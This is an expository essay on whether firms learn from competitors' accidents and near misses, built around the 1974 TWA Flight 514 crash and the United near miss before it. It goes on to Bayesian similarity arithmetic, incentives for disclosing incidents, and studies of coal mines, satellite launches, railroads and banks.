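# Whether firms learn from their competitors' failures

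## What it takes to learn from another firm's accident

An organization learns vicariously when it changes its practice because of what happened to another organization, and directly when it does so because of its own experience. Vicarious learning matters most where failures are rare and very damaging. Airlines and nuclear operators cannot wait to suffer every possible accident themselves, and developers of advanced AI models now face a similar problem. Competitors often use the same equipment and much the same procedures, so an accident at one may expose a weakness that the others share. The others may look for that weakness, or they may decide that the accident only shows what was wrong with the firm that had it.

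An accident is an unintended event that causes harm or loss. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. In the autumn of 1974, an American airline had a near miss while approaching a runway. About six weeks later, another American airline, which never heard about the near miss, had an accident on the same approach.

### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 flying from Indianapolis to Washington, struck Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles International Airport. All 92 people aboard died. The crew had diverted to Dulles because high crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National, the planned destination. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the accident in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines,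 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

The aircraft was level at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport, when the controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without any altitude restriction. The captain took this to mean that he could descend straight to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown in the side view on his approach chart. That view covered only the last part of the approach. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet between Front Royal and an intersection called Round Hill. The captain noticed this figure during the descent, discussed it with his crew and concluded that it did not apply to them. The crew believed that a controller would not clear them for the approach until they were clear of all obstructions, while the controller believed that the crew were doing their own navigation and were responsible for staying clear of the ground.

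In October another airline's crew had made nearly the same descent and landed safely. The NTSB did not name the airline, but CALLBACK's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an anniversary article in NASA's aviation safety bulletin, identifies it as United. The United captain also thought the clearance let him descend at once to 1,800 feet. He had looked at the chart's side view and overlooked the higher minimum altitude on the other drawing. The crew realized how early they had come down only when they went back over the chart after landing.

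They reported it under a programme United had started in January 1974, which let pilots report hazards anonymously and without punishment. A United representative contacted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future issue this clearance closer in, at about 30 nautical miles, and would watch such flights on radar when other duties allowed. United also went over the approach with several of its pilots, all of whom read the chart correctly. It decided that it did not need to change its procedures or recommend anything to the FAA, and it sent its own crews a notice. Its first reminder was that "cleared for approach" generally put the crew on their own, the point the TWA captain got wrong.

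According to NASA's *ASRS*, a short account of the shared reporting system that grew out of the crash, no method existed at the time for passing such knowledge to other operators. This is a little generous to United, whose promise of anonymity, as the NTSB described it, covered information that would identify individuals and so allowed a warning to competitors with the names removed. United's review seems to have discouraged such a warning, because if several pilots read the chart correctly, the trouble looks like one crew's mistake. But a pilot who studies a chart in a review is in a different position from a captain who expected another runway and got this one late in the flight.

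TWA had written to the FAA on July 1, 1970, about approach clearances issued without an altitude, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study. That December it sent its controllers a notice about the possible misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice the following June, after saying it would move the provisions into its handbooks. In 1974 the controllers' handbook still did not define "radar arrival", the term that determined whether a flight like 514 received an altitude restriction. TWA had therefore known of the general hazard for four years, but it had not heard that the hazard had just nearly killed a planeload of people at a particular runway.

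### Five steps

For one firm's bad experience to change another firm's practice, five things have to happen:

1. The firm hears of the event.
2. It learns what caused the event, in enough detail to recognize the same causes elsewhere.
3. It judges those causes relevant to itself.
4. It changes something, such as a procedure, a design or a training course.
5. It keeps the change after attention has moved on and the people who remember the event have left.

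TWA lost its chance at the first step. Nobody can know whether a copy of United's notice would have saved the flight, because TWA's managers would still have had to take it seriously and get it to their crews within weeks. The similarity between the two airlines would have helped. Similarity means how far two firms share the technology, practices, suppliers or markets that bear on a failure, and here it was close to complete, since both airlines flew the same approach under the same controllers and read charts from the same publisher. But TWA's managers could easily have dismissed the report because United's captain had overlooked a printed number. Asking the controller a question could also have helped. About half an hour before the crash, the pilot of a third airline received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude, and ended up with a radar-guided approach.

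*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), defines learning from failure as identifying events, finding their causes, and finding and implementing solutions. That definition suits learning from a firm's own accidents, because the firm seldom doubts that they are relevant. When the accident is another firm's, it must also judge whether the accident is relevant, and it can get this wrong even when it knows all the facts. The review uses the term "spurious success" for events like United's October landing, in which a faulty process still produces a good outcome. An airline that counted only outcomes would have logged that flight as a normal arrival, but United learned of the event because the crew reported it.

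The fifth step comes from an older paper, *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988). The field usually starts from its claim that organizations learn by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". Routines here include rules, procedures and technologies, as well as the beliefs that support them. A routine can outlast the people who devised it, so newcomers inherit the lesson without having lived through the history. But routines also decay, and Levitt and March list causes such as a large influx of new members, weak control over distant units, and disuse, which makes old knowledge hard to retrieve. Safety lessons are especially vulnerable, because people who follow a precaution against a rare event are seldom reminded why it exists.

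Firms can get help with these steps from third parties, which are investigators, regulators, insurers and other outsiders that draw lessons from an accident and pass them on. They can also get help from industry bodies, which firms in one industry set up and fund to act for them jointly. After the crash, the NTSB held a public hearing, published the causes and sent the FAA 14 recommendations. Nobody had done anything comparable after the near miss, although the same misunderstanding was behind it.

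### Cheap evidence of doubtful quality

A competitor's accident is attractive evidence because another firm has suffered the harm, and most firms could not gather such evidence by themselves. *Boeing 727-231*, the FAA's page of lessons from Flight 514, puts the rate of crashes in which a sound aircraft under control hits the ground at one in three million flights before warning equipment spread, and at less than one in 20 million afterwards. An airline with 300,000 flights a year would expect one such crash in a decade at the older rate, and one in more than 65 years at the newer rate. Ten airlines of that size would together have had about one a year at the older rate, and each could in principle have studied all of them.

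Levitt and March describe a problem they call the paucity of experience. Organizations experience too few events to understand the complex situations they face, especially when each danger is very unlikely. One remedy they suggest is to draw on the experience of others, but they warn that shared experience can produce "remarkably incomplete or flawed understandings".

Retellings of the United near miss have changed or left out details that affect its lesson. In the abstract of *Early Warning*, a work on confidential reporting systems, the United crew fly in good weather, see the mountain and correct their mistake. In the NTSB's account the crew noticed nothing until they were on the ground, and NASA adds that it was night. An airline that read only the abstract might conclude that good visibility protected the aircraft and that only flights in cloud were at risk, although nothing the crew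 noticed had protected it. Jackman (2016), in *NASA’s ASRS Marking 40 Years*, quotes the NASA bulletin's description of the two events as an "identical clearance misunderstanding". Both captains did misunderstand the clearance in the same way, but they made different mistakes with the chart. One missed the 3,400-foot minimum, and the other saw it and reasoned that it did not apply. A clearer chart would plainly have helped the captain who missed the minimum, but the other also needed to know what the clearance meant.

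Those errors were unintentional, but others arise because of what is at stake. Levitt and March observe that after a rare and grave event, conflict over responsibility, accountability and liability muddies the inferences anyone can draw. The firm that knows most about an accident usually has the most to lose from a full account, and its lawyers have a say in what it releases. NASA similarly notes that when a company runs its own reporting system, liability can distort the investigation even inside the firm, and managers may be tempted to suppress findings that would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Outsiders then receive an account shaped by both these internal pressures and the lawyers' review.

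Firms can also overcount the evidence for a lesson, because several reports of an accident may all come from one original, and several firms may have taken their practices from one another. Levitt and March note that organizations tend to exaggerate how much experience supports a shared lesson, and that part of what each learns from the others is its own earlier knowledge coming back to it.

### Learning, imitation and compliance

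Airlines changed a good deal in the months after the crash, but much of this was not learning in the sense of the five steps. The FAA directed all air carriers to fit, by December 1975, a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft closes on terrain too fast. It also rewrote the rules on what pilots must do after receiving an approach clearance. An airline could comply with the equipment order without understanding the accident or deciding whether the causes applied to its own operation, because the FAA had done both for everyone.

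Complying with a rule may improve safety as much as understanding the accident would, or more. The FAA considers the equipment requirement the most significant action that followed the accident. But compliance fixes only what the rule covers. An airline that had understood why the chart's side view misled two crews would also have had a reason to check its other charts for the same gap, even if no rule required it.

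A firm may also imitate others, copying a practice without being ordered to and perhaps without knowing what it guards against. Vicarious learning began as a similar idea. In *Coactive Vicarious Learning*, Myers (2018) traces it to the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on how individuals observe a model and reproduce the behaviour, and argues that observation often fails to convey why the model acted that way. Myers quotes a partner at the consulting firm Bain, who said its library of past presentations offered "a picture of a cake without giving out the recipe". He proposes that the person who had the experience and the person who wants to learn from it talk and work out its meaning together. The theory concerns colleagues and may not apply neatly to companies. If it does, competitors are badly placed to learn from each other's accidents, because they seldom have such conversations about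 them.

Levitt and March define learning from the experience of others more broadly, to include rules that agencies issue, practices that spread by contact between organizations, and ideas that experts and professional schools pass on. These correspond to what sociologists call coercive, mimetic and normative diffusion. The broad definition is useful for describing how practices spread, but it makes the evidence on accidents harder to interpret. If an industry's accident rate falls after one firm's crash, the other firms may have examined themselves, copied a leader or obeyed a regulator, and we cannot tell which from the accident count alone. Timing helps somewhat. In studies that Levitt and March review, of civil service reform in American cities and of weapons purchases by air forces, early adopters tended to be those whom the new practice suited, while later adoption looked more like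 imitation. The most convincing case of learning is a firm that shares the weakness behind another firm's accident and changes the relevant practice before any rule exists.

### Two expectations

One hypothesis is that firms reassess their own risk after a competitor's accident. The accident is evidence about that risk, especially for similar firms, and the information is easy to obtain, so firms have good reason to use it. If this is right, similar firms should change more than dissimilar ones, some of the changes should come before regulators act, and accidents of the same type should become rarer among firms that did not have the first one.

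The opposite expectation is that firms dismiss a competitor's accident. Managers attribute it to something peculiar to the other company, perhaps its crews or its maintenance, and don't change their view of their own risk. Levitt and March argue that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, and that an organization's beliefs about itself can survive a lot of contrary evidence. A company with a clean record can also point to that record. If this is right, managers should respond to an accident elsewhere by saying that their own firm is different and changing little in practice, and sooner or later the same failure should happen again.

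The United near miss could have prompted either response. A TWA manager who heard of it might have seen a captain who overlooked a number on his chart, or a clearance that meant one thing to pilots and another to controllers. The NTSB's finding on Flight 514 supports both readings. Unclear procedures led to the crew's decision to descend, but the captain should still have been able to see from the chart that 1,800 feet was not safe. Dismissal is not always a mistake, because some accidents result from conditions that no other firm shares. A firm that reacted to every accident in its industry would waste effort and might introduce new hazards. It is harder to establish whether firms can tell which accidents concern them.

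## Theory: how much a rival's accident should count, and why firms withhold the facts

A firm that hears of a competitor's accident has to decide how much to revise its estimate of its own risk. It can calculate this using probability theory if it can quantify how similar it is to the competitor. That similarity depends on what caused the accident, and the firm that knows the cause often harms itself by disclosing it.

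### What one accident is worth as evidence

In a hypothetical industry, every firm is either sound or weak. A sound firm has a 1% chance of an accident each year, and a weak firm has a 20% chance. One firm in ten is weak, but nobody knows which ones. Any given firm therefore starts with a 10% chance of being weak and a 2.9% chance of an accident each year.

Then a rival has an accident. Among 1,000 such firms, 100 are weak, and about 20 of those have an accident in a given year. The other 900 are sound, and about nine of those have one. Weak firms thus account for 20 of the 29 accidents, so the rival is now 69% likely to be weak and 31% likely to be sound but unlucky.

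How much of this applies to the first firm depends on how similar the two firms are. Let *s* be the probability that they share a condition, so that both are weak or both are sound, and assume that their conditions are otherwise unrelated. The first firm's chance of being weak is then 0.69*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*).

| Similarity (*s*) | Chance that the firm is weak | Expected accident risk per year |
|---|---|---|
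| 0 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 13.0% |

A manager who dismisses the accident is implicitly claiming that *s* is low. To believe that the firm's risk is still under 4%, the manager has to believe that *s* is below about 0.1. This may be true, but it is a strong claim about two firms that buy the same equipment and hire from the same pool of people. Differences in size, nationality and reputation come to mind most easily, but they lower *s* only if they are related to the cause of the accident.

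News of a rival's accident doesn't help a firm choose *s* unless the firm also learns the cause. In this example, a rival is equally likely to have an accident whether or not it shares the firm's condition, so the news alone leaves *s* unchanged. If investigators trace the accident to a valve that both firms use, *s* rises towards 1, but if they trace it to a practice that the firm never adopted, *s* falls towards 0.

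Managers may also point to their own clean record, and this argument has some merit. After five years without an accident, a firm's chance of being weak falls from 10% to 3.7%. If a rival then has an accident and the rival's earlier record is unknown, the chance rises to 18% for firms with an initial *s* of 0.5 and 37% for those with an initial *s* of 0.9. The clean record helps partly because two firms with different histories are a little less likely to be alike. But at the higher similarity, the chance of being weak still rises tenfold, and the expected risk is about 8% a year.

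Whether a firm should act on the higher risk depends on the cost of an audit. Suppose an accident costs 100, an audit that always finds the weakness costs 3, and repairing the weakness costs 4. The repair cuts the yearly risk from 20% to 1%, which saves 19 on average in the first year, so finding a weakness is worth 15 after the cost of the repair. Before the rival's accident, an audit would have returned 1.5 on average, less than its cost of 3. An audit is worth its cost once the firm's chance of being weak passes 20%, which happens when *s* is about 0.17. A firm that declines to audit at an *s* of 0.1 is therefore acting sensibly, at least if it looks only one year ahead.

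Real audits miss some weaknesses. If this one missed half of them, *s* would have to exceed about 0.5 for the audit to pay for itself in the first year. Passing would also be less reassuring than managers might think, because at an *s* of 0.5, a firm that passed would still have a 25% chance of being weak, well above the 10% it started with.

### Pooling the records of many plants

*s* is a matter of judgement when there are only two firms, but when many plants run similar equipment, analysts can estimate from the records how alike the plants are. Nuclear risk analysts have a strong reason to do this, because a single plant may run a pump for years without a failure, which gives them little evidence of how often such pumps fail.

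Their tool is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, derived "generic" distributions of failure rates from published information, used them as the starting point for any plant, and then modified them with the plant's own data. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, applied the theorem twice, first to build the generic distribution from failure data and then to specialize it to the particular machine or system.

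The generic distribution describes how failure rates vary from plant to plant, and its width has the same role as *s* above. If the distribution is narrow, the plants are much alike, so one plant's failures are good evidence about another. The wider it is, the more the estimate for each plant has to depend on that plant's own history.

Suppose pumps of a certain type fail an average of 0.1 times a year across the industry, and one plant's pump has run for five years without failing. From its own record alone, the plant would estimate a failure rate of zero, which is implausible. If the generic distribution is a gamma distribution, the revised estimate is a weighted average of the industry's rate and the plant's own rate. The industry's weight is *b*/(*b* + *T*), where *T* is the plant's own years of experience and *b* is the number of years of experience the generic distribution is worth.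 The narrower the distribution, the larger *b* is.

| Variation between plants | *b* | Weight on the industry's rate | Estimated failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 years | 29% | 0.029 |
| Moderate | 10 years | 67% | 0.067 |
| Narrow | 100 years | 95% | 0.095 |

As the plant gains its own experience, other plants' records count for less. In the moderate case, the industry's weight would fall to 20% after 40 years.

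The method also shows why a competitor's accident should change a firm's risk estimate only slightly if that kind of failure is familiar, but may need to change it a lot if nobody has seen it before. If an industry has seen ten failures in 100 pump-years and treats all the pumps as identical, an eleventh failure soon afterwards raises the estimate only from about 0.10 to 0.11 failures per pump per year. In the invented industry of sound and weak firms, a single accident could more than quadruple a firm's expected risk because the firms had so little experience.

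When plants vary widely, a pooled estimate can depend heavily on the mathematical shape the analyst chose for the generic distribution. The analyst must also leave the plant's own record out of the first stage if it will be used in the second. Otherwise the record counts twice, which is the kind of overcounting that Levitt and March describe. Pooling also suits pumps better than management, because pumps of one type are numerous and engineers can count both their failures and their running time. Few industries keep a comparable count of how often control-room crews misunderstand an instruction, or of how often they could have done so.

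### The failures that drop out of sight

Any such estimate needs the records of firms that failed as well as those that survived. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that organizations usually learn from a biased sample. The organizations they can observe are those that survived when many others did not, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. As a result, they can form false beliefs about which practices work.

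To see how this could affect safety, suppose that out of 200 firms, half pay for an expensive inspection and half skip it. Over some years, accidents ruin 20 of the firms that skipped it and none of the firms that paid. A survey of the industry would then cover only the 180 surviving firms, none of which has had a ruinous accident. The 80 that skipped the inspection would have lower costs and look better managed. The inspection would therefore look like a waste of money, and a firm that skipped it for that reason would be copying a practice that ruined a fifth of the firms that tried it.

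Denrell also thinks that people describe the same conduct differently once they know how it turned out. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) article about his work, he says that we take a good outcome as a sign of visionary management and a bad one as a sign of recklessness, although many random events beyond managers' control affect how a firm performs. If managers call a rival reckless after an accident but call their own firm efficient for what may be the same practice, they lower their estimate of *s* without any evidence.

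The opposite bias is also possible. The press covers a spectacular accident at length and has no reason to cover the years in which other firms ran the same equipment safely. Managers who hear only about the accidents will overestimate how dangerous the equipment is, so they also need to know about the uneventful years. Denrell concedes that allowing for the missing failures would not be enough to identify what makes firms succeed, because the data contain too many variables and too much chance.

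### Why no firm discloses alone

The firm that had the accident or near miss has most of the facts that would settle *s*. Suppose five competitors have each had a near miss that the others have not heard about. Disclosing a near miss costs the firm 4, in lawyers' time, worried customers and possible lawsuits, but is worth 2 to each of the other four, which can check for the same weakness.

A firm that discloses alone loses 4, while the other four gain 8 between them. If all five disclose, each gains 8 from the others' disclosures and loses 4 from its own, for a net gain of 4. But a firm is 4 better off staying silent, whatever the others do. When the other four disclose, for example, a silent firm gains 8, while a firm that joins them gains 4. Every firm can work this out, so none discloses, and all five forgo the net gain of 4.

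Repeating the exchange can change the outcome. If the firms face this choice every year, and all stop sharing for good once they catch anyone holding back, a firm that withholds gains 4 this year and loses 4 in every later year. It will therefore disclose if it values a gain next year at least half as much as the same gain this year, as most firms would. But if the exchange happens only once in ten years, a firm that discounts the future by 10% a year values the next gain at less than 40% of the present one, and sharing collapses. Near misses are therefore a better basis for exchange than accidents, because they happen more often.

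Near misses are also easier to hide. If the other firms discover only one in four concealed events, a firm will keep disclosing only if it values the next round at least 80% as much as the present one. An industry body with the same detection rate would have to fine the firm more than 16 to outweigh the 4 it saves by staying silent.

Removing firms' names from reports might reduce the cost of disclosure from 4 to 1, if most of the damage comes from customers and lawyers knowing whose report it was. In an industry of five firms, however, readers may guess the name anyway. Removing names also usually means removing details that readers need to judge whether the event concerns them. If the benefit to each reader fell from 2 to 1 as a result, full disclosure would leave every firm 3 ahead, compared with 4 when reports carry names. Giving up 1 is a small loss if anonymity persuades firms to take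 part, although a firm acting purely for itself would still save 1 by disclosing nothing.

Legal protection lowers the cost of sharing a report without removing detail from it. A law might stop plaintiffs from using a shared report in court, or exempt it from freedom-of-information requests. American firms had raised both lawsuits and such requests as concerns about sharing reports of computer breaches, according to *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005). If lawsuits made up 2 of the 4, protection would halve the cost. Under repeated exchange, a firm would then need to value the next round at only a quarter of the present one. But people harmed by the firm may lose evidence they need, unless the law protects only the report and still lets courts examine the underlying facts.

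### Two models of sharing between competitors

In the five-firm example, the cost of 4 was an assumption. Economists who study computer security have built models in which the reluctance to share results from the firms' own decisions. They took up the subject because the US government was encouraging industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies would tell each other about attacks and remedies. Unlike most accidents, a computer breach usually involves an attacker, but the affected firm's incentives are much the same.

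Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each protect one set of data. A firm chooses its security spending *x* to minimize *P*(*x*, *y*)*L* + *x*, where *P* is the probability of a breach, *y* is the part of the other firm's spending that benefits this firm through sharing, and *L* is the loss from a breach. If the other firm spends 8 and passes on half of what it learns, *y* is 4.

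They first assume that someone can force both firms to share at no cost. Each firm then spends no more than before, and its spending and expected losses combined always fall. In one example, the firms would spend 10 and 8 without sharing. If the first shares a quarter of its information and the second shares half, they spend just under 7 and about 6.3 and are exactly as secure as before. The second firm should spend about 8.45 to minimize the two firms' combined costs, but it spends less because it ignores how its spending helps the first.

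Sharing information does not necessarily make firms more secure. The effect depends on how well one firm's spending substitutes for the other's. Under one of the paper's formulas, with a breach costing 100, a firm alone spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives information worth 3 from its partner, it spends 4 and its chance of a breach falls to 5%. Under another formula, with the same loss, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than the increase in its expected loss. But the calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the sharing arrangement. Where an accident can kill passengers or neighbours, a change that makes firms richer and accidents a little more likely is not clearly an improvement.

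In Gordon and colleagues' model, when firms can choose how much to share, both share nothing. If one firm shares more, its partner can spend less and then has less to pass back, so the firm that shared ends up with higher costs. The most obvious reason for silence is that a firm may profit from a rival's breach by taking its customers. Gordon and colleagues note this but leave it out of the model to show that sharing can fail without it.

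Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing organization charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy. The subsidy would equal the losses the other firm could expect if both shared fully and spent the right amount on security, so in that case the payments would cancel out on average. A firm that withheld a useful warning would have to pay for the breach it might have prevented. The scheme would be difficult to run because the organization would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affected its risk. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies for sharing, government-subsidized insurance and regulation, and warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

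Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by taking customers into account. In their model, two firms with competing products decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm because the information may leak and frighten customers away, some of them to the rival. Gal-Or and Ghose cite the software company Next Generation Software Services, which cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems. In January 2003 the company claimed that CERT had passed information about vulnerabilities to third parties, including potential competitors.

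Sharing information about breaches also benefits a firm indirectly. Customers trust a rival's product more when they know the rival is learning from other firms' breaches. Demand for the rival's product grows and the rival raises its price, which lets the sharing firm charge more as well. Up to a point, this gain outweighs the losses from leaks, so both firms share some information. A firm that shares or invests more also leads its competitor to do the same.

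In this model, larger firms share more, and, more surprisingly, so do firms whose products are closer substitutes. A price war would do more damage to firms with similar products, so they gain more from anything that softens it. If one firm commits before the other joins, both share more than they would if they decided at the same time. Even so, they share less than they would if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit, and the best level for society is higher still. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want the law to let firms coordinate their sharing but not their prices.

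The hopeful result depends partly on the model's assumption that, when nobody is sharing, the gain in demand from a small amount of sharing outweighs the harm from leaks. If sharing reduced the rival's demand, both firms would share nothing, as Gordon and colleagues found. The incentive to share also weakens when the information lowers the rival's cost per unit, because the rival can then cut its prices. A firm therefore has more reason to publish a lesson that reassures customers about the whole industry than one that lowers a competitor's costs.

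Neither paper tests its model against firms' behaviour, and the evidence they cite is thin. Gordon and colleagues mention a 2002 survey that asked companies whom they notified after a security incident. About 48% of those who answered said they notified no one, and under 10% said they notified an ISAC. This fits the pessimistic model better, but the survey cannot show whether companies kept quiet for strategic reasons or because most of their incidents were trivial. InfraGard, a sharing network between American business and the FBI, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003. Membership growth is even weaker evidence about sharing, because a company can join just to receive information from others.

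### A shared reputation

Both models leave out the possibility that a firm's accident directly damages its rivals. This can happen when outsiders cannot tell the firms apart. A passenger who reads about a crash may avoid flying altogether, and a town that hears of a gas leak may oppose every chemical plant. These firms have a reputation commons, meaning a shared reputation that any one of them can damage. King, Lenox and Barnett use the term in the title of a 2002 book chapter, *Strategic responses to the reputation commons problem*.

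A shared reputation gives firms in the five-firm example more reason to disclose. Suppose that an accident at any firm does 10 of damage to the reputation of each of the others, and that disclosing a near miss lowers the chance of an accident at each of the other four by ten percentage points. The firm that discloses then saves itself 4 in expected damage to its own reputation, which equals the cost of disclosure. If the damage from each accident is greater than 10, the firm gains by warning its rivals even if they never warn it in return.

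Firms may also set up an industry body to protect the reputation they share. American chemical companies started Responsible Care, a joint safety and environmental programme, in 1989 in response to poor public opinion of the industry (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one American chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry formed a new self-regulatory institution. The smaller harm benefits the firms, but it could mean that their plants had become safer or only that outsiders had become calmer.

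*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" public good, a shared benefit whose level depends on whoever contributes least. A careful company then gains little from further improving its own plants while a careless one remains in the industry, and may do better to spend the money helping the careless one.

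But after an accident, a firm can also try to separate its reputation from the industry's by telling customers and regulators that its own plants are different and that the accident was the other company's fault. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, call this a tension between collective and competitive strategies for managing reputation. The same firm may want its rivals to be safer and also want the public to believe that it was always safer than they were.

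Whether disowning a rival works depends on what outsiders can see. *Toward An Input Based Perspective On Categorization*, a study of how investors react to chemical accidents, assumes that they look at the substance involved. After an accident, investors should mark down other firms in proportion to how much of the substance they use, and more heavily if regulators had already imposed sanctions on it. Such investors would be making their own estimate of *s*. A firm that used none of the substance would then have little need to disown its rival, while a heavy user would be unlikely to succeed if it tried.

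A firm's public statements are therefore a poor guide to what it has learned. Managers can tell reporters that nothing similar could happen at their company and order an audit the same day. They might have good reason to do both, because publicly admitting a similarity could alarm customers and help a future plaintiff. But the people who would have to carry out the audit might also believe the public statement.

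## Accident statistics: do firms become safer after others' accidents?

Accident records are harder to embellish than public statements. If firms learn from their rivals' accidents, their own accident rates should fall as accidents accumulate elsewhere in the industry. Researchers studying railroads, coal mines, airlines and banks have mostly reported this pattern, but their usual method has flaws that can produce it even when no firm learns.

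### How the studies measure learning

Most of the studies use a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while the other factors stay the same. The outcome is usually a firm's accident rate in a given year, and the equation has roughly this form:

*Rate* = *a* + *b* × *Own* + *c* × *Others* + *d* × *Volume* + *error*

*Own* is the number of earlier accidents at the firm, *Others* is the number in the rest of the industry, and *Volume* is how much the firm operates, such as its number of flights. *Error* is the variation the other terms don't explain. A negative *b* suggests direct learning, and a negative *c* suggests vicarious learning. Researchers often give each firm its own value of *a*, known as a firm effect, to account for lasting differences between firms, such as mountainous routes. Some use survival as the outcome instead, testing whether a firm is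 less likely to go out of business after others have failed.

Old accidents probably matter less than recent ones, so researchers often discount them. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They gave events from one year ago full weight, those from two years ago two-thirds and those from three years ago one-third, and ignored anything older. In the simplest version of their model, *b* is −0.041. An airline that had one more event last year could therefore expect 0.041 fewer events per 100,000 departures this year, which is about 1% of the average rate of 4.07.

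The equation also gives each accident the same effect as the one before. But *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) found that, among US commercial banks founded between 1984 and 1998, a bank's own recoveries from near-collapse improved its chances of survival only after it had enough of them, and did harm at low levels. Kim and colleagues suggest that managers draw the wrong lessons from a few events. If firms misread a rival's first accident in the same way, a single coefficient could not show that early and later accidents have different effects.

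### Small effects at many coal mines

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined fatal accidents at US coal mines from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that organizations learned from their own disasters and from others'. According to Brigham Young University, where Madsen taught, the data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents. A fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, and lowered the chance at any mine in the country by about 2.5 to 3%.

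The national fall of 2.5 to 3% is small, but it applies to thousands of mines. The industry had about 39 fatal incidents a year, so the fall would prevent roughly one a year. Madsen estimates that a single mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so even an 85% cut in its risk would prevent very few accidents. If the estimates are right, nearly all the safety benefit of a fatal accident goes to other mines.

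The national figure is hard to take literally, though. If each of a year's 39 accidents lowered the risk by 2.5%, together they would lower it by more than 60%, which seems too much to attribute to learning. The effect on other mines also strengthened three or four years after an accident before tapering off, and BYU thinks heightened regulation is the likely reason. If so, only the earlier, weaker part of the effect could come from mine operators who acted before a new rule required them to.

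The estimate for the same mine has a different weakness, which is that it may depend on few accidents. At the average rate, the mines behind those 938 incidents would have had only seven or eight more fatal accidents within two years if nothing had changed, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Both numbers would be higher if mines that have accidents are larger or more dangerous than average, as they probably are. Some mines may also have closed after the accident, which would reduce later accidents even if the firm had learned nothing.

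The protection that an accident gave the mine where it happened began to fade after two years, and after about five the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen could not tell why from his data, but he pointed out that 37% of the industry's employees leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those present at an accident would still be at the mine five years later. Such turnover would fit the decay of routines that Levitt and March describe.

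### When organizations look beyond their own failures

Organizations that launch satellites seem to keep their lessons longer. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) compared what they learn from failure and from success. The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in the magazine strategy+business. Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. A year after a failure, they had kept 89% of what they learned from it, compared with 34% for a success. At those rates, about 56% of the lessons from a failure would remain after five years, and less than 1% of those from a success.

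Those figures concern an organization's own launches. An account in The Space Review, an online magazine, describes how launch organizations responded to each other's failures. It says NASA centres thought of each other as competitors and would almost certainly dismiss each other's lessons as irrelevant. A year after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA repeated the same type of countdown mistakes when it lost an Atlas Centaur rocket. The US Air Force, by contrast, had examined and modified its own processes. An anecdote cannot show how common such dismissal was, but lawsuits and lost customers can hardly explain it here, since it happened inside one agency.

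Firms may pay more attention to others when their own results surprise them. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied the accident costs of US Class 1 freight railroads, the largest size class, from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, meaning the rate it could be expected to aim for. A railroad benefited mainly from its own operating and accident experience when the two rates were close, but it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads when they diverged.

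Baum and Dahlin attribute this to where managers look for solutions. A railroad that is performing as expected refines what it already does, while one far from its target searches more widely. If they are right, firms that are meeting their safety targets benefit least from a rival's accident, even though they may have the same weakness as the rival.

### Similarity, severity and variety

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, tested a version of the prediction that firms learn more from similar firms, measuring learning by the survival of US commercial banks. They compared failures and near-failures in a bank's own geographic market with those elsewhere, and those at other banks with those at thrifts, the savings institutions that compete with banks for deposits and home loans. Local failures and near-failures improved a bank's chances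 of survival more than distant ones did, whether they happened to banks or to thrifts.

Kim and Miner attribute this to local experience being easier to obtain and more applicable. A bank may learn more from a neighbour because it hears the details, or because the two lend to the same kinds of borrowers, and we cannot tell which from distance alone. A business failure is not an accident, but it raises a similar question for rivals, who must decide whether the failed bank was badly run or whether their own loans have the same defect.

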